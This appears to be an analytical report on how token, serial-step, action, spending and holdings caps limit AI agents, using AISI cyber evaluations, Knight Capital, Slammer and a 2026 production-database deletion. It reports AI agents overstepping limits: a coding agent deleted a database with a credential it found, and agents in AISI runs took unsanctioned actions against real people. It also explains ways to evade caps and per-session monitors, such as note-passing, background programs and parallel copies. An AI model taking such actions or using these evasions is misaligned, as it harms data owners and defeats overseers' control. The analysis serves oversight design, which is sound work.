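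Suppose an operator caps an agent at 100,000 serial tokens, and the agent works in rounds, each time trying something, reading the result and deciding what to change. If each round takes 2,000 tokens, it gets 50 rounds. A plan that needs 500 rounds is out of reach whether the agent runs at 54 tokens per second or 1,000. Running ten thousand copies doesn't help either, because each round depends on the result of the one before. Winning a suspicious person's trust by message might be such a plan, and so might improving a program when each version builds on tests of the last.

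Running copies can still increase the progress made in each round. Suppose each try has a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement. One agent can expect about five improvements in its 50 rounds. If it runs 100 copies that each try a different change in every round, and keeps the best result, it will find an improvement in almost every round, or about 50 in total. The 50-round cap still rules out a plan that needs 500 improvements one after another.

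The cap does almost nothing to limit tasks that need only a short chain of steps. The key search that Rivest and colleagues rejected is one of these, since a computer can test each key without knowing the results of the others. If a short attempt to break into a server works one time in a thousand, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 5,000 have a 99 per cent chance. The attempts can all run at once under the same cap.

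An agent that can run programs has another way around a cap on tokens. It could write a short program to do repeated squaring, start it with one command and wait, writing no tokens while the program runs. Fabrot's processor did more than 700,000 squarings a second. To cap serial steps, the operator also has to limit how long such programs run.

### Short tasks that pass notes on

Fabrot could turn his computer off when he went on holiday because a solver needs to save only a remainder a few hundred digits long and a count of the squarings done so far. If a rule had limited each computer to one day on the puzzle, about 1,200 computers could have solved it in turn, each passing those two numbers to the next.

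Language-model agents can do the same with written notes, as Carlini's compiler agents did. Writing the notes uses up part of each session. If sessions are limited to 100,000 tokens and notes take up 10,000 of them, a million tokens of other work takes twelve sessions instead of ten. Reading the notes takes few serial steps, because a transformer can process a whole text in parallel. The bigger drawback is probably that notes leave things out. The state of the squaring puzzle fits into one number, but an agent halfway through a negotiation or a large program has much more to record and may miss some of it.

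Measuring opaque serial depth does not reveal such a chain. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a system's opaque depth stays the same when it summarizes its own work in text, keeps written memories or exchanges written messages with other agents. A plan can therefore grow arbitrarily long while each stretch of opaque computation stays short. A monitor can read the notes, which is an advantage over latent reasoning, but a monitor that sees one session at a time may find nothing wrong in any session.

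An operator can carry the count over from one session to the next by storing it with the notes. If a session ends after 80,000 serial tokens, any session that reads its notes starts counting from 80,000. A session that reads several sets of notes starts from the highest count, because the longest chain determines the depth. This works only if the operator's software monitors every place where one session can leave something for the next, including accounts on outside websites and messages to people who might answer later.

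## What a token budget buys: the UK AI Security Institute's network exercises

A cap on compute also limits work done in parallel, unlike a cap on serial steps. For a language model, this cap is usually a token budget. Software counts the tokens the model reads and writes, and stops the run when the total reaches the limit. During 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, measured how much models can do within such budgets.

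### A 32-step exercise

Several of the measurements use The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a model must complete a sequence of 32 steps to reach protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so the exercise is easier than attacking a well-protected company.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for runs of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten runs. Its average was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

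AISI's *More compute, more capability* also reports that no model finished the exercise on a budget under 30 million tokens. A 10-million-token cap would therefore have prevented every complete run, but not the steps that models finished before reaching the cap.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on the exercise with the same 100-million-token limit. Three were still improving when they reached it. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving at a low score, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The newest, a later version of Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high score. A slightly lower limit would have lowered the scores of the three models that were still improving and made little difference to the other two.

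### Equal gains from each doubling

AISI also uses a set of short, separate security tasks, which give a clearer picture of how success depends on the budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an example of what a larger budget might reveal, AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points:

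success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget / 2 million).

A cap has to be very tight to have much effect on a curve like this. Halving the budget from 50 million to 25 million tokens lowers the success rate only from 30 per cent to about 25 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent requires cutting the original budget by 96 per cent.

The smooth curve is an average over many tasks. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies little from run to run, measured on a logarithmic scale. Success on a single task therefore climbs steeply over a narrow range of budgets, and the average rises smoothly because that range differs between tasks. AISI found that the range depends on how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long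 task and billions for a week-long task. A token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first and has almost no effect on short ones.

This matters when a rule limits each run but not the number of runs. Suppose the imaginary model may use 2 million tokens per run and can be restarted any number of times. If every run has a 5 per cent chance of success, a success would take 20 runs on average, or 40 million tokens. With 50-million-token runs and a 30 per cent chance, a success would take up to 167 million tokens on average, so the model would need fewer tokens per success under the stricter limit.

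But an average of 5 per cent could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, in which case restarting gains nothing. Jorgensen and colleagues' result suggests that real tasks are closer to this second case. A measurement of cost per success by AISI and the security company Irregular suggests the same. On difficult tasks, the cost was high at small budgets, fell as the budget grew, and rose again once the extra tokens went mainly to runs that had already gone wrong. If short attempts were as good as long ones, the smallest budgets would have had the lowest cost per success.

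The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of work. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though they used only twelve problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, going from about 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one of the models it tested gained little from much larger budgets, even on security tasks. More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its work and try again, for instance by running a program. A cap of a million tokens therefore probably doesn't restrict the advice a medical model gives.

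### Better models under the same cap

With each generation, models can do more within the same token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate it would have reached about 45 minutes by April. Mythos Preview arrived that month and, within the same budget, succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but eight hours is 30 times the length measured for Sonnet 4.5.

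The same thing happened on The Last Ones. Within weeks of the first result, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, up from the earlier version's three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at whether newer models solve tasks that older ones couldn't, solve the same tasks more reliably, or solve them with fewer tokens. Most of the progress came from solving new tasks and from greater reliability, but using fewer tokens also mattered on the short security tasks. Their statistical model implies that, for a typical task, the newest model (April 2026) needed about a quarter of the output tokens that the oldest (April 2025) did. They found no significant reduction in token use on FrontierMath or on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10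 to 30 per cent of tasks.

A cap weakens partly because it covers only the run, while much of the computation behind a result took place in training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to make up for it. At that ratio, a 100-million-token budget for one model is equivalent to about 4 million tokens for a similar model trained with ten times the compute. The ratio varies between tasks, so this is only a rough guide. Training doesn't appear in any run's budget because the developer pays for it once. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that the developer can spread this cost over all later use.

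By December 2026, models had also solved a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an exercise with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 in model use, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A limit of $200 per run would have stopped more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs but let at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's finish.

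AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error may explain some of the difference in cost between the two models. Shorter outputs may also contribute, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models do better on demanding tasks while using fewer output tokens.

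### Tokens, operations and money

People use "compute" for at least three quantities: tokens, arithmetic operations and money. A limit on one only loosely limits the others.

A common rule of thumb is that a model does about two operations (single multiplications or additions) per token for each parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers set during training. A model that uses 10 billion parameters does about 20 billion operations per token, and one that uses 200 billion does about 400 billion, so the same 10-million-token budget allows the larger model 20 times as much arithmetic. An operator usually can't convert tokens to operations for a closed model, because its developer keeps the number of parameters secret.

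Tokens don't measure useful work very precisely either. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gave six models the same mathematics problems with no tight token limit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 4,844 tokens on average and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus used 18,099. A cap of 8,000 would usually be enough for the first model but would stop the second less than halfway through a typical problem.

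AISI's token budgets count everything the model reads, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, use up to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. They limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per turn, so most of the total must be text the model read. A budget of 16 million output tokens would allow far more new work than AISI's budget of the same size.

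The cost in money depends on all of this and on the provider's prices. Providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. They charge very little for rereading text they have recently processed, because they cache intermediate results instead of computing them again. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Anthropic's prices in November 2026. At those prices, an agent that spends $100 on only one kind of token can buy the following amounts.

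| Kind of token | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output, fast mode | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Output, standard | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| New input | 12.5 million | 25 million |
| Input reread from the cache | 500 million | 500 million |

Real agents use a mixture of token types. Suppose that each turn an agent rereads 50,000 tokens from the cache, takes in 2,000 new ones, which the provider caches for the next turn, and writes 1,000. With Fable 5.2 a turn costs 7 cents, so $100 pays for about 1,430 turns and 76 million tokens. With Opus 5.5 a turn costs 4 cents, so $100 pays for 2,500 turns and 132 million tokens. Without the cache, a turn with Fable 5.2 costs 46 cents, so $100 pays for about 220 turns and 12 million tokens.

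A dollar limit also allows more tokens when prices fall. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same sum buys 25 per cent more tokens. Anthropic charges double for fast mode, which generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, so an agent using it gets half as many tokens under a dollar limit but the same number under a token limit.

A model with cheaper tokens may not make a task cheaper. Franzen reports that on a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting cost $12.82 for a nearly identical score, even though Opus tokens cost half as much. A $10 limit would therefore cover the average task with Fable but not with Opus.

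### One budget for every copy

An agent can use more tokens within a time limit by making copies of itself, but not within a shared token budget. If it starts nine copies, each of the ten agents gets a tenth of the budget, as long as the meter counts the tokens they all use.

Running multiple copies can still help under a shared budget, because ten short attempts sometimes beat one long one. For each of five sets of tasks, McFadyen and colleagues compared two ways of using the largest budget they had tested: giving it all to one run, or splitting it equally among ten independent runs. They counted the ten runs as a success if any succeeded.

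| Tasks | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 63% | 65% |

The large gains came on questions that a model answers without tools. They also make ten runs look better than they are, since somebody has to recognize which of ten medical answers is the good one. On the three sets where a model has to build something up over many turns, splitting the budget helped only slightly, and only near the largest budgets tested. Newer models gained less than older ones. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

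*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines when splitting a token budget among separate attempts becomes worthwhile. It compares long sessions with independent attempts using Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one of the same kind, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the first side, so repeated independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Agents in long sessions gained faster than that at first, but by the largest budgets every system was gaining more slowly. An agent with a large fixed budget can therefore have a reason to divide its work among parallel sessions.

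Copies that cooperate also use tokens to tell one another what they have done. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this with a chain of steps and a thinking budget of b tokens per step. An agent that does m steps and then writes a summary of o tokens for the next agent has b − o/m tokens left for each step. With 1,000 tokens per step, ten steps per agent and a 2,000-token summary, that leaves 800 tokens per step. A time limit has no such effect if the agents can write their summaries quickly, so a token budget discourages unnecessary delegation more strongly.

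### What fits inside the budget

A token budget large enough for substantial legitimate work is also enough for many harmful plans. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy cost an estimated $50 in model use. In separate work, AISI reports that a frontier model found a serious security weakness for less than £150 in tokens. The output tokens for the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem cost about $240,000 at the price used earlier, which would pay for more than 1,400 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. An operator could set a much lower budget for a smaller job, but a programming task that takes a person a week may still need more tokens than a break-in.

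A model that already knows the route needs far fewer tokens, just as it needs fewer serial steps. Models needed at least 30 million tokens for The Last Ones partly because they had to work out the route themselves. If an agent had a written account of all 32 steps and used 20,000 tokens on each, it would finish after 640,000 tokens, well under even the 2.5-million-token cap. The account could come from training data, a website or notes from an earlier run. McFadyen and colleagues mention a similar problem with their FrontierMath results, since newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

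A token budget also doesn't count the computation done by programs the model starts, such as the squaring program described earlier. Agents don't always use this gap well. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens each and asked them to turn their abilities into efficient programs that could handle very large workloads, and many did it badly. One agent misread a shortened file listing, concluded that a workload of millions of items contained only 49, answered those and stopped with almost all of its budget unused. Other agents ran out of tokens, and some did much better when the experimenters let them continue.

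A token count also does not distinguish between permitted and forbidden actions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine security evaluation in July 2026 in which agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

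## Counting actions: Knight Capital's orders and a database deleted in one call

The effect of an action limit depends on what counts as one action and how much a single action can do. Both differed greatly between a 2012 trading failure and the 2026 deletion of a company's database.

### 212 orders or four million

Knight Capital was a brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' orders (*parent orders*) and sent smaller *child orders* to the exchanges to fill them. SMARS was conventional software, but AI agents that call tools raise the same question of what to count.

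According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), SMARS in 2012 still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 it installed new software that reused the old code's activation setting, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, customer orders with that setting activated the old code on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded.

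In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

A limit on customer orders would not have helped, because 212 is a small number for such a firm. Each led to almost 19,000 trades on average. A limit on orders sent to the market might have helped, but it is unclear how many there were. The SEC's order refers to "millions" of child orders and 4 million trades, while its press release gives more than 4 million orders. The number of orders can't be worked out from the number of trades, because one order can result in several trades or none.

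The table shows estimates of what different limits would have done. The estimates count each trade as one market order and assume that all 212 customer orders arrived at the opening, that trades came at a steady rate of about 1,500 per second, and that the loss grew in proportion to the number of trades.

| Limit | Market orders let through | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customer orders | 4 million | $460 million |
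| 1,000 market orders per second | 2.7 million | $310 million |
| 100 market orders per second | 270,000 | $31 million |
| 100,000 market orders per day | 100,000 | $12 million |
| One minute of processing per customer order | 89,000 | $10 million |
| 100 market orders per customer order | 21,200 | $2.4 million |
| $2 million of unwanted positions | 1,200 | $140,000 |

Some of these limits would have been hard to use. SMARS accounted for one per cent or more of all US trading in listed shares, so a cap tight enough to prevent a large loss might have stopped ordinary trading by mid-morning. A daily cap would also have blocked the orders Knight needed to sell the unwanted shares. A time limit on the router would have had to allow a full trading day of six and a half hours, more than eight times as long as the failure lasted.

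A limit on message rate mainly gives people time to step in. At 100 orders per second, someone who switched off the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $3.5 million. But Knight's staff couldn't find the cause quickly. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

Knight already had the $2 million limit in the table, on the account where unexplained positions collected, but it wasn't connected to the router. Unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. SEC rules already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset capital limits or that looked erroneous because of their price, size or signs of duplication. A capital limit works here because it adds up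 dollars, regardless of how many orders the router splits them into.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held customers' live data. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

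The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it found that some login credentials didn't match. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway, with one command, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains. The volume held the production database and its backups.

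Railway confirmed the main facts. Its statement, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, but Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, though the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. The nine-second figure comes from Crane, and Railway's statement doesn't give a duration.

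Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, which the agent could not reach.

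The agent took several actions to find the access token, but only one that changed anything. A limit of one change would have allowed the deletion, as would any practical time limit. The three-line command would have used almost none of a token budget. An access token that could manage only web domains would have prevented the deletion.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a similar case from February 2026. A coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a single command, `terraform destroy`, and deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The data came back a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

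### How much fits into one action

The effect of a command depends on the system that receives it. Kaya and colleagues gave small language models routine database jobs with hidden hazards and measured what remained lost after each database's own recovery tools had run. With default settings, agents caused permanent losses in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, compared with 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite. The test set-up accounts for some of the gap, because the researchers had cleared a log that might have helped MySQL recover. Many of the losses also involved only a backup copy. On another system, Valkey, agents in 23 of the 57 trials with losses meant to empty the staging data but emptied production instead. Every connection to Valkey started in the production database, where the same short command did much more harm.

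An action can also start a process that goes on acting. Each of Knight's customer orders did this by accident, and an agent can do it deliberately by scheduling a job, hiring a contractor or starting sub-agents. A program that copies itself from computer to computer is an extreme case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes by how reversible they are. It labels moving funds "irreversible", but it labels creating sub-agents or giving them credentials "amplifying", because their effect depends on what the sub-agents then do.

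Even the number of tool calls depends on how the agent groups its work. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, the SQL databases accepted several statements in one call. An agent with ten calls left and forty changes to make can put four changes in each call, or write a script that makes all forty. A tight limit on calls encourages this batching, which makes each call harder for a person to review.

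An action limit leaves planning untouched, as BoMAI's fixed number of steps did. Suppose a system may make A attempts at something and each has an independent probability p of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^A.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts give the system just under a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the system instead spends a month studying the target and rehearsing on a private copy of its software, it might raise its chance of success to 60 per cent with a single attempt. Any limit above zero still allows one well-planned act. Lowering the limit also makes planning more valuable, because the system has fewer chances to correct a mistake.

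### What a count does prevent

Action limits work well against plans that need many attempts. If a bank card locks after three wrong PINs, a thief who guesses at random has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding the four-digit number. A thousand copies of the thief would do no better if they all shared the same three attempts.

An action limit also makes broad probing much harder. An agent limited to 100 outside actions can check only 1 per cent of a list of 10,000 companies for unprotected servers, however fast it runs. For the break-ins that work one time in a thousand, a shared cap of 50 attempts cuts the chance of at least one success from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent.

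The same applies to trial and error. The 100 copies that could expect about 50 improvements in 50 rounds needed 5,000 tries. If each try is an action and the copies share a cap of 50, they can expect only five improvements.

A cap on actions is less effective when each test reveals a lot. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, because each answer halves the number that remain. A cap of twenty actions therefore stops a system that tries possibilities one at a time, but not one that can find such questions.

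To keep accumulation slow, a limit on the number of actions must be combined with a limit on the size of each one. If each action can gain at most v dollars, A actions can gain at most Av dollars. Knight's trades each added about $1,660 to its unwanted positions, so a cap of 1,000 trades of that size would have kept the total below $1.7 million. Without a maximum size, the agent could gain as much in one large trade.

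All of these results require one count for the whole group of agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a company that was willing to risk $250,000 in total. Each of its purchasing agents could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it ordered. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every purchase was within the individual limits. The company's exposure stayed within $250,000 with ten agents, but it averaged 2.4 times that amount with fifty and reached 48 times with a thousand.

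A limit on turns can stop an agent before it reports damage it has already caused. Kaya and colleagues gave each agent 15 turns, and in 17 per cent of the trials that caused damage, the agent ran out of turns before reporting what it had done. An operator could avoid this by reserving a final turn for the report.

### Charging for the effect

One reply to these problems is to give each action a weight based on its effect and to limit the total weight. If c(e) is the charge for an action e and B is the budget, the rule is

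c(e₁) + c(e₂) + … + c(eₙ) ≤ B.

Counting actions is the special case in which every charge is 1. When charges differ, the rule can block even the first action if its charge exceeds B, whereas a limit of one or more actions always allows the first. If the charge for deleting a storage volume had exceeded the Cursor agent's entire budget, software enforcing the budget would have blocked the command or asked a person to approve it.

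Mohammadi bases the charge on the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery. A cancelled draft order would cost very little, a completed order more, and a signed long-term contract more still. In the simulation, the company could recover 75 per cent of a purchase's value on average, but the system cautiously charged 52 per cent of the purchase price, enough to cover the loss in 95 per cent of cases. A $250,000 budget then allowed about $480,000 of purchases, and the company stayed within its limit in all 300 runs. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones, the limits on individual transfers let all of it through, but the budget let through only $459,000, however small the pieces were.

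Someone has to decide beforehand which actions a person or system can undo. *POLAR* (2026) uses the classical definition from automated planning: an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the original state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds practical conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Restoring a saved file can also erase work that a colleague did in the meantime.

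Even people who study these judgements find them difficult. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for actions that nobody can undo. Sufi then reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the draft classification, 67 were higher and six were lower. Some ratings differed because it was unclear whether outsiders might see a change or who could reverse it. The ratings came from one co-author, who mostly approved an AI system's suggestions, so they don't properly measure how often experts agree, but they suggest that the classes leave much room for interpretation.

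A Railway user who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion command sent directly to Railway's servers took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both, which made deletions easier to undo without any change to the agent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools, so a better model or prompt cannot make undoing it easier.

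Reach is just as hard to judge from the command alone. The command to Railway identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and nothing in it showed that the volume held production data. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one shows the risk of letting an agent set its own charges. In Mohammadi's scheme, separate trusted software sets the charges and applies the highest matching charge to any action it can't identify. Waghmare and Sufi similarly put unknown calls in R4.

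In Mohammadi's simulation, halving the correct charges caused the company to exceed its limit in 32 per cent of runs, with no warning from the system. Charging four times too much kept the company safe but allowed only 5 per cent of the proposed purchases by value. An operator will soon notice charges that are too high, because agents can't do their work, but may not notice charges that are too low until after a loss.

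The right charge for an action can also depend on other actions. Mohammadi tested a case in which the event that prompted all the agents to buy also reduced the recoverable share from 75 to 25 per cent. The company then exceeded its limit in 59 per cent of runs, although the system's records showed no problem. Knight had a similar problem because its own orders moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A charge based on the normal cost of one extra trade would have been too low for the millionth trade.

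Sub-agents are easier to handle, because their actions can count against the budget of the agent that started them. Messages are harder, because they can be equally irreversible but differ in how much harm they could do. Waghmare and Sufi put any content deliberately sent to outsiders in R4, since deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. That covers both an email confirming a car booking and an email containing the whole customer list, so a budget that allows the first and blocks the second must also depend on potential harm.

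## Ten minutes of the Slammer worm: fast growth inside a cap

A message can also turn the computer that receives it into a sender. Slammer, which spread across the internet this way on 25 January 2003, was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. It fit in a single 404-byte packet. Launching it may have taken only one action, because infected machines sent all the later copies.

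In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the machines it could infect. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses and thought the true number was higher. An earlier worm, Code Red, infected over 359,000 machines in July 2001, but the number infected took about 37 minutes to double.

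Slammer's copies overloaded networks with traffic, though the worm contained no instructions to damage or steal anything. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues mention cancelled flights, failures in Bank of America's cash machines and trouble with emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington.

### From one machine to 75,000

If a number starts at N₀ and doubles every d seconds, then after t seconds it is

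N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/d),

and it reaches a cap K after

t = d · log₂(K/N₀).

Going from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each comes to 138 seconds. Raising the cap to 150,000 machines would have added only one more doubling, or 8.5 seconds. A cap of 750 machines, 1 per cent of the total, would have been reached after 81 seconds.

The doubling time depended on how quickly each copy found new machines. In the early phase, each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 packets per second to random addresses. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 machines were vulnerable, one packet in 57,000 reached one of them. Each infected machine would therefore find a new one about every 14 seconds. Because new copies started searching immediately, the total would double in about ten seconds, which is close to the measured figure.

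Moore and colleagues also report that each machine infected about seven others per minute, and they treat this as equivalent to the 8.5-second doubling time. At that rate, each machine would infect another every 8.5 seconds on average, but the total would double every 5.9 seconds. The worm would then reach 75,000 machines in 96 seconds instead of 138.

The real spread took longer for two reasons. First, as more machines became infected, more packets went to machines that already had the worm. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve,

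N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d)),

which looks like plain doubling at first and flattens as it approaches K. With Slammer's numbers, it reaches half of the vulnerable machines after 138 seconds and 90 per cent after 165. This effect therefore explains less than half a minute of delay.

The second reason was congestion. The total rate peaked at about 55 million packets per second, roughly three minutes after the start. Fewer than 14,000 machines, each sending 4,000 packets per second, could have produced that much traffic. Divided among 75,000 machines, it comes to only about 730 packets per second each. From then on, newly infected machines mostly competed with the others for the same connections, so they added little to the speed of the spread. Moore and colleagues calculate that even at the peak rate, the worm needed a little over ten minutes to scan 90 per cent of the internet.

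### A ceiling does not slow the climb

The number of vulnerable machines acted as a cap on holdings, a limit on how much a system can have in total. It also affected Slammer's speed, because rarer targets are harder to find by chance. Moore and colleagues estimate that a similar worm could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour. But a cap set by an operator doesn't make resources harder to find. If Slammer's author had programmed the worm to stop at 1,000 machines, it would still have reached that number in 85 seconds.

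If a system doubles every d seconds, a time limit of T seconds allows it to grow by a factor of 2^(T/d). One minute was enough for Slammer to grow from one machine to about 130. Without congestion, five minutes would have been enough to fill the cap. An hour allows a worm like Code Red to grow about threefold. A time limit therefore restrains this kind of growth only if it is short compared with the doubling time. As with the deadlines discussed earlier, the limit's effect depends on the fastest available way of acquiring resources.

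Incident responders can also be too slow to contain such fast growth. Many sites began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, which was quick for a Saturday morning, and the packets were unusually easy to recognise. Blocking reduced the traffic but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Even Knight Capital's staff had more time to respond, at 45 minutes. Sites could have prevented infection by installing the repair that Microsoft had released for the software six months earlier.

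### Why the first machine hardly mattered

Suppose a strict compute cap had shut down the computer that launched Slammer after it infected one other machine. The second machine would have kept spreading the worm, but there would have been one infected machine at that point instead of two. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, so the cap would have delayed the whole spread by about that long.

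The first infection took about 57,000 packets on average, or 14 seconds of sending at the early rate. A cap on the launching machine that allowed this many packets would not have stopped the rest of the spread, because each newly infected machine sent packets of its own. By the end, the launching machine was one of 75,000 and did a correspondingly small share of the work, and a meter on it would have counted only that share.

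If *every* machine had been limited to one packet per second instead of 4,000, the doubling time would have been about nine and a half hours, and the worm would have taken more than six days to reach 75,000 machines. That would have given people time to repair many of them. But the limit would have had to be in place before the worm arrived, on computers that belonged to thousands of different owners.

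### Holdings, spending and rate

Operators can cap a system's holdings (how much it has at one time), its total spending, and its rate of acquisition (how much it adds per hour). Suppose an agent starts with one server rented at $2 an hour and can double the number of servers every ten minutes, because each server helps to set up others. The table shows what each cap would do on its own.

| Cap | Servers after two hours | Spent by then | Time to reach 1,000 servers |
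|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | $1,970 | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 servers at a time | 1,000 | $1,160 | 100 minutes |
| $2,000 in total | 4,096 | $1,970 | 100 minutes |
| 10 new servers per hour | about 20 | about $40 | about 100 hours |

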